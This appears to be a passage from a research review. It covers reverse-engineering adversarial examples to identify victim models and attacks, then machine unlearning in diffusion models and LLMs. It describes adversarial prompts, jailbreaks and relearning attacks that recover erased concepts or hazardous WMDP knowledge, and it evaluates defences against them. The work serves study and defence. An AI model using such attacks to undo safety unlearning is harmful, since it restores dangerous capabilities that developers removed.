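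For the main experiments, they attacked ImageNet photographs using five victim models and three attacks: PGD, the one-step attack FGSM, and Carlini–Wagner (CW), which penalizes the size of the change instead of fixing a budget. They used 37,500 attacked images for training and 28,000 for testing. In the table, pixel error is the average distance between the estimated and true clean images, and the percentages give the share of clean and attacked predictions recovered.

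| Test | Measure | Plain denoising | Denoised Smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in training | Pixel error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| | Clean predictions | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| | Attacked predictions | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |
| AutoAttack (unseen) | Clean predictions | 84.69% | 92.64% | 94.58% |
| | Attacked predictions | 85.53% | 83.30% | 88.39% |
| Feature Attack (unseen) | Clean predictions | 82.90% | 90.75% | 93.25% |
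| | Attacked predictions | 26.97% | 35.84% | 63.48% |
| Adaptive attack | Clean predictions | 33.20% | 27.27% | 36.29% |
| | Attacked predictions | 51.21% | 55.41% | 57.11% |

CDD-RED recovered the clean prediction twice as often as plain denoising, but its pixel error was 40% larger. Denoised Smoothing, a defence from 2020, trains on pixel error and clean predictions but not on attacked predictions. It did slightly better than CDD-RED on clean predictions, so a developer who only wants correct answers gains little from the newer method. CDD-RED described the attack better than Denoised Smoothing. It recovered the attacked prediction eight percentage points more often, and its pixel error was about a third smaller.

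Nearly all of the gain over plain denoising came from the prediction terms. When Gong and colleagues set λ to zero and kept the transformations, clean recovery was only 47.61%. Replacing VGG19 with an adversarially trained network lowered the full method's clean recovery to 57.88%, which they attribute to the lower accuracy of robust models on clean images.

CDD-RED worked well on AutoAttack, which was not in its training data, but those attacks were apparently milder, since plain denoising also improved sharply. It did much worse on Wasserstein attacks, which limit how far an attacker can move brightness between pixels rather than how much each pixel can change. On these attacks, it recovered 97.50% of clean predictions but only 37.50% of attacked ones, barely more than plain denoising's 35.00%.

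The adaptive attack ran PGD through the denoiser with a budget of 20/255. Clean recovery fell to 36.29%, so an attacker who knows about the denoiser defeats it almost two-thirds of the time. The estimated perturbation still reproduced the attacked prediction in 57.11% of cases, which suggests that CDD-RED is more useful for studying an attack than for stopping one.

In an appendix, Gong and colleagues compared the estimated perturbation of a new attack with those of known attacks. The estimated perturbation from a PGD attack on AlexNet was most similar to that from a PGD attack on VGG19, a network with a similar architecture. Although this was only one example, it suggests that a perturbation may contain information about the victim model.

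### Inferring the victim model

In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Jiancheng Liu, Sijia Liu and colleagues (2023) tested that idea on 135 victim models. They trained one for each combination of five architectures, three kernel sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity. Kernel size is the width of the image patch that a filter covers, the activation function is the nonlinear step between layers, and sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has removed.

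They attacked these models with seven methods, including ZO-signSGD, a gradient-free attack from a 2019 paper that Sijia Liu led. They then trained a small network with four convolutional layers to predict the victim model's attributes, a task they call model parsing. The network's input was the attacked image, a perturbation estimated by a denoiser of the same type as CDD-RED's, or the true perturbation.

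The following results are for CIFAR-10 attacks on one architecture, ResNet9. Each is the average accuracy across kernel size, activation function and sparsity. Each attribute has three possible values, so guessing gives about 33%.

| Attack | Information from the victim model | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Exact gradient, one step | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
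| PGD | Exact gradient, many steps | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| CW | Exact gradient, many steps | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| ZO-signSGD | Gradient estimated from queries | 42.48% | 61.20% | 84.87% |
| NES | Gradient estimated from queries | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square | Answers to random changes | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

The parser works best when given the true perturbation, because the original picture contains no information about the victim model and hides the perturbation, which does. For the CW attack, the parser's accuracy was almost 97% with the true perturbation but hardly better than guessing with the attacked image.

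The attacks differ because they use the victim model in different ways. PGD adds up signed gradients, and a gradient is a product of the derivatives of every layer. The kernels determine which neighbouring pixels influence each other, and the activation function's slope contributes to the gradient at each layer, so both affect the pattern of the perturbation. ZO-signSGD and NES use only noisy estimates of the gradient. Square tries random changes and keeps those that help, so the victim model affects which changes are kept but not what they look like. Yao and colleagues found that adversarially trained victim models were harder to identify and had smaller gradients.

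When the parser also had to identify the architecture, it got all four attributes of a PGD attack right 73.11% of the time from the true perturbation and 46.05% of the time from the estimate. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. From the true perturbation, the parser identified sparsity correctly about 80% of the time and each of the other attributes more than 95% of the time.

These scores may overstate how well the parser recognizes the attributes themselves. The test images were new, but the attacks on them targeted the same victim models as the training attacks, with only one model per combination. The parser could therefore have learned to recognize individual models. A fairer test would use models with the same attributes, retrained from different random starting weights. Accuracy fell rapidly when Yao and colleagues tested the parser on an architecture it had not seen in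 training.

Accuracy also fell on unseen attack types, because the perturbation depends on the attack algorithm too. PGD takes steps of equal size in every pixel when the limit applies to each pixel, but larger steps where the gradient is larger when the limit applies to the total squared change. A parser trained on attacks with one kind of limit did better on attacks with the same kind of limit than on others. Training on four attack types together improved accuracy on all the others except Square. Accuracy also fell when attack strength differed between training and testing.

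Model parsing could be most useful for transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Among 27 versions of ResNet9, the parser usually identified the source model. It made more mistakes when an attack transferred easily, because the two models then had similar gradients. Yao and colleagues used this as the basis for a defence, giving the target model a different kernel size, activation function and sparsity from the source. Accuracy under the transferred attacks rose from 0% to 66.3%, with no loss on clean images. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who learned of the change could compute new ones.

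### Fingerprints of the attack algorithm

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, tried to identify the attack instead of the victim model. They worked at a separate company and also had DARPA funding. Their 17 classes were four attacks at four strengths each, plus an adversarial patch, all on a small subset of ImageNet. A classifier identified the correct class 99.4% of the time from the true perturbation and 54.84% of the time from the attacked image, with large differences between training runs.

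To estimate the perturbation, they compressed the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracted the compressed version from the attacked image. This raised accuracy to 85.05% without any trained denoiser. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail where attacks make their changes, so the difference contains a good part of the perturbation. When they added four more strengths of one attack, all close together, accuracy from the JPEG estimate fell to 72.11%, compared with 97.18% from the true perturbation.

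Nicholson and Emanuele, like Yao and colleagues, found that an estimated perturbation is much more informative than the attacked image but less informative than the true perturbation. Better estimates should therefore improve both kinds of identification. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test adaptive attacks, though a classifier that relies on faint patterns in an image is itself an obvious target for adversarial examples.

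### Generated images

*Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a short book, extends the group's work to the second half of DARPA's aim, which concerns media that deceive people. Two chapters cover perturbation estimation and model parsing. Another two deal with generated images, one on inferring information about the model that made an image and the other on finding which parts of an image someone has manipulated.

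The idea for model parsing came from earlier work on generated images, where the problem is easier. A generative model produces every pixel, so its design can leave a consistent trace in everything it makes, whereas a victim model affects an adversarial example only through the gradients or answers the attacker gets from it. Recent results on generated images are accordingly strong. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, identified with 98.9% accuracy which of 25 generators had made an image.

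### Use and tests since 2024

There is little sign that other researchers have used or retested CDD-RED or model parsing since 2024. Yao and colleagues presented the model-parsing paper at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025, and Yao covered the subject in a Michigan State doctoral thesis, *Reverse Engineer of Deceptions* (2025). A separate team, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), had already applied a similar idea to speech in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, identifying the victim model behind attacks on systems that recognize a speaker's voice. Liu's group has since moved on to unlearning, including ways to detect its traces in a model.

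*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) shows a limit of RED. It describes an attacker by what they believe about the target model, which changes they can make, and what they want. It proves that, for linear models, a single attack does not determine these three things, because for any choice of two, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. For example, an attacker who changes only the first of two inputs may believe that the second doesn't matter, or may find it much harder to change.

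The theorem is consistent with the high accuracy of model parsing, because the parser chooses from a short list of models and has seen many attacks on each, but it shows how much the parser relies on that list. In experiments with polynomial classifiers, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's aims and abilities almost perfectly on synthetic data. They did worse on the attacker's beliefs about the model, which are closest to what a parser infers. The score for beliefs ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 depending on the number of input values, where 0 means no improvement on the starting assumption and 1 means complete knowledge. With 12 input values it was about 0.5, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly helped.

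A wrong guess about the attacker can still be useful for defence. On a set of handwritten digits, Choi and colleagues recovered almost nothing about the attacker's beliefs, but training against the attacker they inferred gave 95 to 97% of the improvement available from knowing the real one. That improvement was only 6.5 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. They also gave their method the clean inputs, and therefore the exact perturbations. An investigator with only an attacked image would have to estimate these first.

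## Attack and defence carried into machine unlearning (2023–2026)

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data, or a chosen ability, from a trained model without full retraining. Research on it grew out of data-protection law, especially the "right to be forgotten". The surest way to remove the influence of data is to retrain the model without that data. For a large language model this costs too much, and the developer often can't tell which training documents taught the model a particular fact. Researchers therefore adjust the existing weights and accept an approximate result.

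Liu's group was publishing on unlearning in image models by 2023. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) then surveyed unlearning for language models in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They distinguish removing the influence of data, which mainly serves copyright and privacy, from removing an ability, which they call "more practical for AI alignment and safety". Examples of the latter include making a model forget how to give instructions for chemical or biological weapons, and removing hidden triggers that an attacker planted during training. They also see a practical advantage over training on human feedback, the usual way to align a model, because collecting bad outputs from user reports is easier than paying people to write good ones. They conclude that "unlearning will be a valuable tool for making LLMs more trustworthy",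 but that further progress requires a different approach to the problem.

Most methods minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

min over θ of f(θ) + λ · r(θ)

The forget loss f applies to the forget set, examples of what the model should forget. The retain loss r applies to other data and protects the model's general ability. The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, but it has no lower bound, so training can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a loss that levels off at zero as the forgotten answer becomes much less likely than in the original model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random vector.

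### Testing unlearning with attacks

An unlearned model that fails direct questions may still answer rephrased ones, so Liu and his co-authors call for adversarial tests. These tests use paraphrases, translations, questions that combine several facts, or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. In a relearning attack, brief further training brings back what a developer made the model forget. The attacker needs access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so this attack matters most for models that anyone can download. Even storing the weights at lower precision can bring back copyrighted text.

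The survey draws on research into adversarial examples. Some developers only filter a model's inputs or add instructions to its prompt, and Liu and colleagues compare this with "obfuscated gradients", a weakness of early image defences that seemed robust until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. They also propose "adversarial unlearning", a two-player game in which the defender unlearns while an attacker tries to recover the forgotten material. They cite Madry's adversarial training and the Fast-BAT paper, and suggest using fast adversarial training to reduce the computation the game requires. The survey is Liu's clearest statement that the robustness work informs his plans for unlearning.

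### AdvUnlearn

The group had already tried such a game on image generators. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Yimeng Zhang led the paper, and Yihua Zhang, who had led Fast-BAT, was a co-author.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise from random static step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network, the UNet, uses them to estimate the noise at each step. An existing method, ESD, erases a concept such as nudity by retraining the UNet. It measures how the original model's noise estimate for the concept differs from its estimate for an empty prompt, and trains the new model to shift its estimate in the opposite direction. Ordinary prompts then no longer produce the concept, but adversarial prompts often still do.

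AdvUnlearn makes erasure the upper problem and the search for an adversarial prompt the lower one:

min over θ of U(θ, c\*(θ)), where c\*(θ) = argmin over allowed c of A(θ, c)

U is the unlearning loss. A measures how far the erased model's output for prompt c is from the original model's output for the forbidden concept, so a low value means the attacker has brought the concept back. The allowed prompts differ from the original prompt by only a few tokens. This limit replaces the pixel budget ε.

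Applying this directly to ESD cut the attack success rate from 73.24% to 43.48% but damaged ordinary images. Their FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 18.18 to 26.48. To limit this damage, Zhang and his co-authors added a penalty for changing the model's output on 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" an everyday object. A language model had first filtered out prompts related to the erased concept. They also trained the text encoder instead of the UNet. The results for nudity are below, and lower is better in both columns.

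| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn, with retained prompts | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, with retained prompts | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| AdvUnlearn, one-step attack | Text encoder | 28.87% | 19.92 |

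Neither remedy was enough alone. The retained prompts restored most of the image quality but lost 21 of the 30 points of robustness gained. Training the text encoder with plain ESD almost eliminated successful attacks, but only by ruining the generator. Together, the two remedies reduced attack success to 21.13% with an FID of 19.34, though images matched their prompts slightly less well than under ESD.

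The text encoder has fewer parameters than the UNet, and users can move it to another model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the training model, the new encoder lowered attack success from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, which is less similar, the rate fell only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

These figures come from UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches over text. The attack used in training instead adjusted the numerical embedding of a token placed before the prompt. Against an attack that could feed the model arbitrary embeddings instead of words, the success rate was 39.44% for nudity. It rose from 2% to 28% for the style of Van Gogh and from 14% to 48% for parachutes. This attack requires deeper access than an ordinary user has, but the gap shows that training against one attack on embeddings gave only limited protection against another.

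Zhang and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn as adversarial training applied to unlearning. They chose the bi-level form so the attacker and defender could have separate objectives. They took the idea of retained prompts from work showing that extra unlabelled images help robust classifiers keep their accuracy. For the one-step variant, which cut the time per iteration from 78.57 to 12.13 seconds, they repeat the Fast-BAT paper's argument that a quadratic problem can approximate the attack.

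AdvUnlearn alternates between finding an adversarial prompt and updating the weights, as ordinary adversarial training does. It does not use the implicit gradient that distinguishes Fast-BAT. Its fast variant is closer to Fast-AT than to Fast-BAT, because its one-step attack keeps the sign operation that Fast-BAT removed.

### Perturbing the weights

AdvUnlearn defends against altered prompts, but a relearning attack changes the model itself. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore replaced the perturbed input of adversarial training with perturbed weights:

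min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of f(θ + δ) ] + λ · r(θ)

The inner problem looks for the small weight change δ that most damages the forgetting. The outer problem looks for weights at which even this change does little harm. If the forget loss is roughly linear nearby, the worst change points along its gradient and has the full length ρ:

δ\* = ρ · ∇f(θ) / ‖∇f(θ)‖₂

Substituting this into f gives approximately f(θ) + ρ‖∇f(θ)‖₂, so the method penalizes steep slopes in the forget loss. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had invented to help models generalize to new data. Fan and his co-authors explicitly compare its use here to adversarial training. Fast-BAT's implicit term also penalizes steep slopes, though with respect to pixels instead of weights, a similarity they don't discuss.

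They tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model, using the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The table converts their scores into the percentage of these questions answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, two passes | 60% | 37% |
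| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM helped most against the weakest attacks. With 60 examples, the protected model still regained 29 points of accuracy. Plain NPO regained 37, which brought it almost back to the original model's level. SAM slightly reduced general knowledge, lowering accuracy on the MMLU test from 44% to 42%.

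The other benchmark, MUSE, tests whether a model has forgotten news articles or Harry Potter books. SAM again reduced how much relearning recovered, both of the exact wording and of the knowledge of the content, and the exact wording was easier to recover. SAM also helped when the relearning data was unrelated to the forgotten material, and on WMDP it kept adversarial prompts from undoing any of the forgetting. Four other smoothing techniques, all used earlier in image robustness research, also improved on plain NPO, but SAM was the strongest overall.

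The min-max form has two weaknesses as a model of relearning. It limits the attacker to a distance ρ, whereas a real attacker can keep training. Fan and colleagues set ρ at 0.01 because 0.1 interfered with unlearning. The min-max form also assumes that the attacker maximizes the forget loss, but someone relearning the material would usually minimize an ordinary training loss. Liu had criticized min-max optimization for this kind of restriction. TAR, a method from another team, simulates relearning during training, and Liu's survey classes it as bi-level optimization.

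### BLUR

Bi-level optimization appears without any attacker in BLUR, which addresses the conflict between forgetting and general ability. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that a weighted sum cannot give forgetting a reliable priority. They put forgetting at the lower level and retention at the upper:

min over θ in Θ of r(θ), where Θ = argmin over θ of f(θ)

The upper level optimizes only over models that already minimize the forget loss. Both losses are the developer's objectives, and neither level represents an attacker trying to recover forgotten information. Both levels also optimize the same weights, so there is no separate lower-level response to differentiate and no implicit gradient.

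Finding the whole set Θ is impossible for a large model. BLUR instead moves the weights against the direction

u = γ∇f + ∇r − ( ⟨∇f, ∇r⟩ / ‖∇f‖² ) · ∇f

The last term removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. If ∇f is (1, 0), ∇r is (−2, 1) and γ is 1, simply adding the gradients gives (−1, 1), and a small step against this raises the forget loss. BLUR gives (1, 1), and a small step against this lowers the forget loss but slightly raises the retain loss, because BLUR prioritizes forgetting. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the group proved that the updates approach a stationary point of the forget loss, though not necessarily its minimum.

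Their experiments support this better than their worked example does. In the example, r is (θ − 2)², f is |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, and the bi-level answer is θ = 1, but the weighted sum r + λf gives the same answer for any λ of at least 1. With NPO on the MUSE news articles, however, the two gradients mostly conflicted, and a fixed weight let the priority switch back and forth between the two objectives during training.

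On those articles, BLUR with NPO's loss lowered the score for forgotten knowledge from 43.9 to 29.0 and raised the score for retained knowledge from 37.5 to 46.7. A model retrained without the articles scored 33.1 and 55.0. On WMDP, BLUR with RMU's losses reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 31.2% to 26.9%, with almost no change in general knowledge. BLUR did not reduce privacy leakage on the news articles, where it and NPO both scored about 109 against an ideal of 0. The main experiments did not include a relearning attack, so they show better forgetting under ordinary questions but not whether the forgetting is more durable.

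Reisizadeh and colleagues present BLUR as an application of classical bi-level optimization, not of adversarial training. Readers have to infer its connection to Fast-BAT from the shared mathematics and two shared authors, Liu and Mingyi Hong. Among the group's earlier methods, BLUR is most similar to pruning, which also used bi-level optimization without an adversary.

### Hidden or removed knowledge

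An attack that recovers forgotten knowledge so quickly suggests that the model still had it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing an answer, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They consider true forgetting the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, but found that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it.

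A relearning attack alone can't show whether unlearning left knowledge in the weights, because the attack may teach the material again. Deeb and Roger devised a test to tell the two apart. They divide the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, unlearn both, retrain on one, and question the model about the other. Any knowledge of the second part that returns must have stayed in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge from models unlearned with leading methods.

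Xiao and his co-authors ran the same test on sharpness-aware unlearning, but made 100 passes over the relearning data, while Fan's team had made at most three. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after relearning. The original model scored 57.6%.

| Unlearning method | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 47.4% |
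| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 28.5% |

SAM gave no protection for NPO, the loss that Fan's team mainly used. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that SAM slows relearning without preventing it. Xiao and colleagues call its benefits limited and inconsistent, which is too harsh for the last row. The base method there alters the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers, and CIR filters out directions that many inputs share. Adding SAM to this combination left 28.5% accuracy, less than the 31.6% that remained when Xiao and colleagues added their own technique instead.

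They also propose that unlearning is fragile because it mostly changes the directions in which the model's activations vary most, and relearning restores those directions first. In their simplified theory, the share recovered along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is about 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where c is a constant. By the time a high-variance direction has recovered 95%, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3%. Their technique therefore concentrates the forgetting in low-variance directions. It focuses on where the weights change, while SAM focuses on how steeply the loss rises around them.

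Liu's own group has since found a different problem. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a study for a conference in February 2027, compared twelve methods on WMDP. Designs meant to be robust, including NPO with SAM, usually did resist relearning and adversarial prompts better. But when models had to write answers instead of choosing among four options, those treated with NPO and related methods often could no longer write properly. In one example, the NPO model answered a biology question by repeating a meaningless fragment. The original model's answers contained the correct fact 70% of the time, RMU's 16% and NPO's 2%, but a model that cannot form a sentence will appear to have forgotten the fact on this measure, whether or not it has.

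Fan and colleagues suggest that this damage may partly explain why NPO-type methods resist adversarial prompts. The same ambiguity arose with the ruined image generator, which had an attack success rate of 3.52% but produced very poor images. Fan and colleagues recommend testing written answers as well as multiple-choice accuracy. They also recommend testing relearning separately from fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and compare this distinction to the one in earlier work between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness.

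### Traces of unlearning

Garbled answers also reveal that someone has altered the model. Liu's group has worked on detecting the traces that unlearning leaves behind, which would let an investigator infer from a model's behaviour that a developer had made it forget something. This is arguably similar to the group's research on reverse engineering of deceptions, in which an investigator used a perturbed image to infer which model an attacker had used. Such a test for unlearning could help a regulator check a company's claim to have removed data, but it could also help an attacker choose which models to target with relearning.
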